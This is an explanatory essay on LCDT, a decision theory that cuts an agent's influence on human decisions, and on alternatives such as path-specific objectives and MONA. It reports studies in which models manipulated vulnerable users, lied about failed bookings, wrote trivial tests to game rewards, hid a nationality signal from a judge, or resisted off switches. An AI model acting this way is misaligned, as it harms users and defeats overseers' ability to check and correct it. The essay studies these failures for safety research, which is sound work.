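A robot that shares a kitchen with a cook needs to predict how its actions will affect the cook. Suppose it takes the knife that the cook is about to use on some carrots, because it wants to open a packet. If it treats the cook as unaffected by its actions, it may predict that the cook will go on chopping with an empty hand. If its causal diagram has an arrow from the knife to the carrots, it will predict that the carrots stay whole. If the carrots depend only on the cook's decision to chop, it will expect them to be ready on time. Collman noticed the same arbitrariness in the kite example. A diagram could make the kite's existence depend on whether the agent burned it or on whether its owner can fly it. These should be equivalent, but they give different answers once the agent's influence on people is cut from the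 diagram.

He suggested adding a node for the person's future options directly after the agent's choice, and treating that node as part of the person. This would remove the contradiction, but the agent would then predict that setting fire to the kite would not burn it, and that many of its other actions would do almost nothing.

### Harm that passes through people

An LCDT agent can also change the result of a person's decision. In another of Collman's examples, an agent rewires two buttons so that each does what the other used to do. The rewiring doesn't affect which button the person presses, but it changes what happens next, and the agent can take that into account.

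Such interference could be helpful. If a tired operator is about to press the wrong button, a severed assistant would have no reason to warn them, but it would have reason to swap the wires. An agent with a bad goal could use the same method to get its own way whatever the person chose. Shimi replied that the agent would make no effort to hide the swap. Collman agreed, but added that it would have no incentive to reveal the swap either.

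His broader worry is that a severed agent will accept any harm done through people for a tiny gain elsewhere. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility includes 1,000 for the person finishing a report and 0.01 for vacuuming now instead of tonight, and the noise would make the person give up on the report. An ordinary robot would wait, but a severed robot thinks the person is equally likely to give up whether or not it vacuums, so it ignores the 1,000 and vacuums now. It would do the same if the report were worth a million. It would still avoid running into the person if its utility counted injuries, because a collision injures someone without depending on anyone's decision.

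Hubinger's answer, as with the agent that deletes itself, was that developers would see such behaviour in training and could correct it. That is reasonable for a robot that vacuums at the wrong moment, since its developers would notice within a day. The answer is weaker for harm that takes months to appear or arises only in situations missing from the training, because an agent can surprise its developers without deceiving them. Shimi also said that he didn't know how to correct bad incentives once developers had caught them. A larger penalty for upsetting people wouldn't work if being upset counts as part of their decisions, which the robot assumes it can't affect. Developers would have to penalise the robot's own actions, for example by forbidding it to vacuum while someone is typing, and they would need to think of each rule themselves.

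### Learning what the person wants

The robot's utility in these examples is already fixed, but in an assistance game, an AI has to infer the goals of the person it serves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

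In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person thinks only about their own two items, they will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that began by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average estimate of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that they have almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

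A severed robot can play its part in this game perfectly, because the person moves first and their choice is already fixed when the robot acts. But the robot can't take the initiative in learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine someone teaching a robot to make coffee. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, or try making a cup so that the person can correct it. Like the clarifying questions in the last section, these actions are useful only because of how the person responds, so a severed robot has no reason to take them.

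### The off-switch game

A robot can also use what a person knows by letting the person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. The robot has three options.

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

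"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person always makes the better choice, a robot that waits for the person to allow its action or switch it off never does worse than one that acts immediately or switches itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value to the person could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action if it would do harm, so an ordinary robot waits.

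When applied to the game, LCDT keeps the arrow from U to the person's decision, because that arrow doesn't lie on a path from the robot's action. The robot therefore still expects the person to allow good actions and stop bad ones. But the person makes this decision only if the robot waits. Let w be the robot's prior probability that it will wait. In the robot's model, the person then makes a decision with probability w and makes no decision with probability 1 − w, whatever the robot does. If the robot waits and the person makes no decision, nothing happens and the payoff is 0.

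| Option | Value to an ordinary robot | Value to a severed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 6 | 6w |

The severed robot waits only if 6w is greater than 2, which means that w must exceed 1/3.

The agent at the door would not ask for help under any prior, because it expected the same help whether or not it asked. In the off-switch game, however, the person's decision affects the outcome only if the robot waits instead of acting at once. The robot can recognize this without expecting to change the decision. A robot using LCDT can therefore have a reason to defer to a person, even though it has no reason to persuade them.

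The more confident the robot is, the higher w has to be for it to wait. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 8 and waiting is actually worth 9, but the severed robot waits only if w exceeds 8/9. If it updates w to match its own behaviour, it will keep waiting if w starts above the threshold and never wait if w starts below it.

The result also depends on when the person decides. If they decided beforehand which actions to allow, perhaps in written instructions that the robot reads only if it waits, the robot's choice can't affect their decision. With no such effect to cut, waiting is worth the full 6 for any w.

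Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against modelling the person as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the switch at random. If the person pressed it half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would act at once. Under LCDT, the severed robot doesn't make this mistake, because it still expects the person's decision to reflect what is good for them.

Real people sometimes choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by supposing that the person allows the action with probability

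P(allow) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the person allows a good action about 73% of the time and a bad one about 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.3, so an ordinary robot still waits, but a severed robot waits only if w is above about 0.6. With a person who makes enough mistakes, even an ordinary robot should stop deferring. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

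Assistance games therefore don't guarantee that a robot will obey. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Carey and Everitt (2023) write in *Human Control* that a robot in an assistance game may also ignore instructions if its initial beliefs about the person's goals are wrong, which is when correction matters most. A low w gives a severed robot another reason to ignore instructions.

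The person also needs to know whether the proposed action is good. A severed robot has no motive to mislead them about it, but no motive to explain it either. (Carey and Everitt note that a related design, which removes an agent's incentive to influence shutdown instructions, also gives it no incentive to inform the person properly.)

### Cooking with a partner

Nobody seems to have tested how an agent that treats humans as causally unaffected by its actions performs on a task shared with a person. The closest experiments compare agents that have learned how people behave with agents that haven't.

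*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, often in a space where they can easily get in each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues trained some AI cooks only with copies of themselves or with other AIs. They trained another with a model of a human player, which had learned to copy people's moves from about half of the roughly 16 games pairs of people played in each kitchen. They also tested a cook that simply copied people. In simulations with a second human model, the cooks trained only with AIs struggled to match the copying cook, and the cook trained with a human model generally did best.

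They then paired 60 people with one AI cook each. The cook trained with the human model scored higher than the cooks trained without it in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks trained without the model usually kept going one way round, colliding with people until the people gave way. The cook trained with the model held its course when carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

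The cooks that trained only with AIs expected their partners to respond to them as copies of themselves would, so they weren't severed. A severed cook would expect the person to take the same route whatever it did, so it would have no reason to keep going in order to make the person move. It could still adapt to a route the person had already chosen.

A severed agent could also be the copying cook. Carroll and colleagues didn't test that cook with real people, but they infer that it would have done worse than the human-trained cook in some kitchens. In those kitchens, a person scored significantly more with the human-trained cook than two people scored together, and an imitator usually can't do better than the people it copies.

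The results also show the danger of a wrong model. A planner that chose its moves using a model of the human did well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different. And because the human model used in training couldn't adapt, no cook trained with it could learn to take advantage of the way real people adapt to a partner.

In a later study, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four different agents. People scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher with CoMeDi, one of the four agents.

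### Sharing the road

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead gave a car a model, learned from human driving, of how a driver would respond to it. In an example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car planned to merge behind a driver when it treated them as a moving obstacle, but with the responsive model it merged in front, predicting that the driver would brake. Without being programmed to do so, the car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to let a driver go first.

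Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that a car that models how people respond to its actions drives more efficiently than one that treats them as moving obstacles. Their car could also learn about drivers by provoking a reaction, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through. A car that assumed its actions didn't affect drivers would have no reason to do this.

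The evidence from real drivers is thin. According to Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, the 2016 study had eight participants, who saw the road from above in a simulator. It relied mostly on looking at average trajectories and on whether the person yielded. They add that researchers usually test cars of this kind on simulated drivers, which are based on simple models known to misrepresent people.

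Planning around people's reactions can also harm those people. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars designed this way were becoming more aggressive, and proposes making them account for courtesy. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate human drivers. Each of its cars considers its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, which is LCDT applied to all drivers but one.

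A severed car wouldn't deliberately bully anyone, but it might not be cautious. A turn signal is meant to affect what other drivers do, so the car would calculate no benefit from using one. Suppose a driver makes room with probability 0.95 if the car signals before merging and 0.6 if it doesn't. A successful merge is worth 1, a crash −10 and staying in lane 0, and signalling subtracts 0.01 for the delay. The car has usually signalled in the past, so its prior is 0.9 for merging with a signal and 0.1 for merging without one.

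| Option | Value the severed car calculates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and merge | 0.055 | 0.44 |
| Merge without signalling | 0.065 | −3.4 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 |

Because of its record of careful driving, the car expects the driver to make room with probability 0.915 whether or not it signals, so it recklessly merges without signalling. Developers could prevent this by requiring it to signal, but as with the vacuuming robot, they would have to anticipate the problem.

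### Building a house together

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the person had a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to building houses in the video game *Minecraft*, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

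The assistant has a neural network that predicts the blueprint and the person's next action. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves by itself and the person. A standard learning method without this separate prediction step produced assistants that learned to build little or nothing, because most of their early attempts were wrong.

The simulated person also had to be realistic. Models that assumed people play almost perfectly finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 games. They compared their assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next and did it for them, like the autocomplete in a programming tool. The other had further training to copy an expert human assistant.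 The table gives averages over 1,000 games with the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained with the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people gave the same ranking, rating the assistant from the assistance game 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the copying assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone.

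This seems to count against the idea that a severed agent can make up for its limits by copying a good helper, though the expert had assisted in only nine recorded games, so the copying assistant had few examples to learn from and any early mistakes could compound. It might be better to copy the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained using the game. After training, that assistant did just as well without searching ahead, so its network already contained most of what it needed to choose good moves.

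The method does not guarantee the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes it as an open problem to find algorithms that provably play these games optimally, and notes that computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general. It proposes a way for both players to learn in communication games, a narrower class of assistance game.

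Much of what people liked about the *Minecraft* assistant doesn't depend on influencing them. It watched a player outline a foundation and then dug it out. When it had built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A severed assistant could assign value to both actions, because placing or removing a block changes the house without requiring a decision from anyone else.

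The assistant would have more trouble getting to the right place. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and walking to the far wall is useful only if the assistant then decides to build there. LCDT makes it treat that later decision, too, as unaffected by its current action. As with the factory, it will set off only if its prior already assigns a high enough probability to building once it arrives.

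## Keeping some helpfulness without a motive to steer people

A severed agent, which treats humans as causally unaffected by its actions, has no reason to manipulate anyone, but it also gives up a lot of useful work. That loss may be worth accepting, because experiments suggest that agents that respond to people's reactions easily learn to exploit them.

### What models learn from people's reactions

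*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and rated it higher if it encouraged them. In another, it tried to book trips with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the therapy users and telling the travel users that their failed bookings had gone through.

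Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% would. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged only them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model scored no differently on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training.

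Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

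These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their feedback was unrealistic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version on real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart. They trained a program to predict which replies would get one, then trained the chatbot on a mixture of this prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the prediction raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The chatbot became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, it ended replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation.

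*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could do more serious harm, by distorting a user's beliefs or values or leading the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also found that a model that scores replies for use in training sometimes gave a higher score to the more harmful reply. These results show that training on approval could reward harmful conversations, though they don't show that Claude was trying to win approval.

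LCDT would remove the motive in all these cases, because a thumbs-up is a user's decision and an LCDT agent assumes it can't affect people's decisions. But an agent that works only for ratings would then also have no reason to book the trip. The models in these studies may not have planned anything, however. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score, so a developer can also address the problem by changing how behavior is scored. Three designs do this and give up less helpfulness than LCDT does.

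### Paying for predicted reactions

Everitt and colleagues propose the first design, for a recommender that could get more clicks by stirring up its users. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The model stays fixed, so changing the user's opinions doesn't affect the recommender's reward.

Suppose a user clicks on a puzzle with probability 0.5 and on an angry political post with probability 0.3, but seeing one angry post raises the probability of clicking on the next to 0.9. Over two rounds, angry posts get an expected 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 clicks and puzzles get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so a recommender rewarded for real clicks shows angry posts. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted for the user as they were before the first round, angry posts score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and puzzles still score 1.0, so it shows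 puzzles. A recommender that treats the user's decisions as unaffected by its actions would have no reason to show one over the other, because clicking is a decision.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. A model trained on whole browsing histories might learn that people who have just seen one angry post click on another, which would bring the incentive back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it on its own. The model will also go out of date as people's tastes change. If developers update it every month and the recommender plans further ahead than that, the recommender again has an incentive to influence people before the next update.

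Of the five kinds of work, this design mainly restores answering and advising, since imitation didn't need restoring. An agent can compare answers by how a typical reader would rate them. It can also recommend the treatment that patients are more likely to accept, because a fixed model can predict how often they follow each recommendation. Teaching benefits less because a fixed pupil can't use what it learns from one hint to help with the next. An assistant would ask which Sam the user meant only if the model predicted that users like such questions, because the model leaves out any benefit from what the assistant does with the reply.

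The agent still has a motive to exploit the weaknesses the user already has. If the original user clicks on angry posts more than puzzles, the recommender will show angry posts. The agent can also exploit the model's mistakes. Meta's chatbot was trained on this kind of score, because the program that predicted hearts stayed fixed during the training. The chatbot still learned its affectionate goodbyes.

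### Cutting only some of the paths

LCDT cuts every path that runs through anyone's decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* lets developers choose which parts of the world an agent should have no reason to influence. The paper calls such a part delicate if it is hard to say what state we want it to be in and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

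V(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where ā is a default action and Z(ā) is the state that the delicate part would have been in if the agent had taken it. The action can still affect U in every other way.

We can apply it to the agent that wanted a door opened and found that a false fire alarm worked better than a request. We treat the person's belief about whether there is a fire as the delicate part, and silence as the default. The agent then evaluates its lie as if the person didn't believe it. If a false alarm that the person doesn't believe opens the door with probability 0.3, the lie is worth 0.28 after its cost, while a plain request is still worth 0.89. The agent therefore makes the request, which neither an LCDT agent nor an unrestricted agent would do.

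But the agent would lie about an injured colleague if that worked better and developers hadn't thought to protect beliefs about injuries. And if there really were a fire, it would have no reason to warn anyone. A path-specific objective can separate good influence from bad only if they take different paths, and true warnings and false alarms both work through people's belief about whether there is a fire.

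The researchers first tried the idea on a small problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path is worth 10 but a person is blocking it, and a long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

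Their second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and the best recommenders periodically replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left the recommenders free to win users' loyalty. This slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still changed, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat.

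Removing the motive to steer people therefore isn't enough if an AI can easily change them by accident. The paper calls a part of the world stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it, though it says stability is hard to prove. LCDT also depends on stability, as the vacuuming robot example showed.

V(a) is also hard to calculate over several steps, because developers need to know what an action would achieve if one of its effects didn't happen. They generally can't learn this from experiments, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. One simple assumption is that the delicate part stays as it is now, which makes the recommender with the fixed model a special case of this design.

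Another special case concerns the instruction to shut down. Carey and Everitt analyse a design called causal indifference, in which an agent chooses its behaviour to maximise

E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(shut down)]

R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S rewards it for shutting down properly. The "do" means the calculation sets the instruction by hand, so the agent can't change how much each case counts. Suppose keeping an emergency brake in repair lowers the normal reward from 10 to 9, and failing to stop when told to carries a penalty of 100. Repairing the brake is worth 9 + 0 = 9 and neglecting it 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent repairs it. It gains nothing from talking the operator out of pressing the brake, because the operator's choice has no effect on either term.

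Causal indifference is better than an older design, utility indifference, in which the agent at first behaves as if nobody will tell it to stop, and so may not maintain its shutdown mechanism. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can give people proper control over shutdown. But they assume that an agent with no motive to influence people will leave them able to recognise when they should stop it. That is a strong assumption, because the agent also has no motive to tell them what it is doing.

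A path-specific objective could restore any of the five kinds of work, depending on what developers protect. For example, a tutor could have a reason to improve a pupil's understanding but none to frighten the pupil, and an assistant could have a reason to ask questions but none to change what the user wants. But the agent would still have a motive to use any path that developers forgot to cut.

Limiting the number of decisions an effect can pass through doesn't work as a substitute for choosing which causal paths to cut. Shimi and Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* defines a graded rule, LCDT[N], which lets an effect pass through N decisions before cutting it. LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as N grows the rule approaches standard causal decision theory.

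The protection already fails at N = 1. This softer rule, LCDT[1], made the agent deceptive in the Iterated Imitation problem. The agent at the door would again lie about a fire, because the lie's effect passes through only one decision. An LCDT[1] agent also modifies itself in every test problem that allows self-modification, except the simple Imitation problem. It no longer defects consistently in front of an overseer, because it now takes the overseer's response into account, so developers would lose the early warning that LCDT was meant to give them.

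### A far-sighted judge for each step

The third design doesn't need a causal diagram. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, separate planning ahead from being rewarded for what happens later. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus all its later ones. MONA trains it to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

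r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is a judge's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The judge gives this opinion without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the judge in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent acts, it can have an incentive to control the immediate situation and its two immediate rewards, but not any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control all of them. The proof applies Everitt and colleagues' rule about paths. Later rewards don't count towards the MONA agent's present choice, so no path through a later situation or reward leads to anything the agent is maximising.

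The researchers tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

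After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were cheating. One agent, asked to write a program that sorts a list, wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, these agents settled on programs that always returned the same value. A MONA agent given the same problem wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on thorough tests that neither group had seen.

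Both groups had received the same scores for their tests and programs. Unlike MONA, ordinary training also credited the agent's test-writing with the program's later success, which gave the agent a reason to write easy tests.

The judge has to predict results without seeing them. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then used its summary to decide whether to accept them. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored about that much. Ordinary agents scored more by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for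 Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision that a fixed model made after reading the summary, MONA agents also learned to hide the nationality this way.

MONA can restore all four kinds of work that LCDT damages, as long as the judge can see the value of each step. A judge who expects the user to answer "Which Sam?" will approve of the question, even though it helps only once the user replies and the agent acts on the reply. If the judge is a person, an agent that treats humans as unaffected by its actions would be indifferent to that approval, as it was in the benchmark where a human scored its answers.

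Unlike most imitators, a MONA agent can also do better than the people it learns from. Suppose the judge scores each action by how well things would go if an expert took over right afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the immediate reward plus this score does at least as well as the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA the agent still has an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step and to flatter a user within a single reply. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, each conversation had only one reply, so MONA would not remove the motive for harmful encouragement if users' ratings were still the reward. It would help in another of their settings, where the model learned to push people towards risky behaviour in its first reply because they then gave higher ratings later.

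MONA also gives up good strategies that the judge can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. A human judge would probably have marked it down. Because of such losses, Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still catch and correct.

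### A tutor choosing its next hint

Suppose a pupil is stuck on an equation a month before an exam. The tutor can say nothing or send one of four messages. The figures are invented.

| Message | Chance the next answer is right | Chance of passing the exam | Chance of passing if the message caused no fear | Judge's estimate of the chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
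| The answer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A guiding question | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| A wrong solution for the pupil to correct | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A threat that the pupil will have to repeat the year | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The threat works by frightening the pupil into revising. The judge disapproves of the threat and underestimates how much a pupil can learn from correcting someone else's mistakes. Each tutor in the next table picks the message that scores best by its own measure.

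| Tutor | What it maximises | Message | Actual chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Passing the exam | The threat | 0.75 |
| Severed | Passing the exam | None | 0.25 |
| Paid for predicted reactions | A fixed model's prediction of the next answer | The answer | 0.30 |
| Path-specific, with fear protected | Passing the exam | The wrong solution | 0.70 |
| MONA | The judge's estimate | The guiding question | 0.60 |

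With an even prior, the severed tutor puts the chance of passing at 0.52 whatever it sends, so it doesn't make the effort. The tutor rewarded for predicted reactions gives away the answer, much like the tutor trained only on a simulated pupil's results. Rewarding it for the predicted exam result wouldn't help. To predict that result, the model would have to include the changes a message causes in the pupil, and the tutor would then choose the threat.

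The path-specific tutor does best without frightening anyone, but it relies on the column that developers would find hardest to fill in, because they can't run a trial in which pupils receive the threat and feel no fear. If they wrongly estimated the figure for this case at 0.72, the tutor would send the threat. It would also send a message that shamed the pupil into working if that was more effective and nobody had listed shame as something to protect.

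The MONA tutor needs only the judge's opinion, which developers can collect before any pupil sees the message. It loses 0.10 because the judge underrates the wrong solution. It could lose more if it learned to explain its choices persuasively. If an argument for giving away the answer raised the judge's estimate from 0.30 to 0.70, the tutor would give away the answer, and the pupil's chance of passing would still be 0.30.
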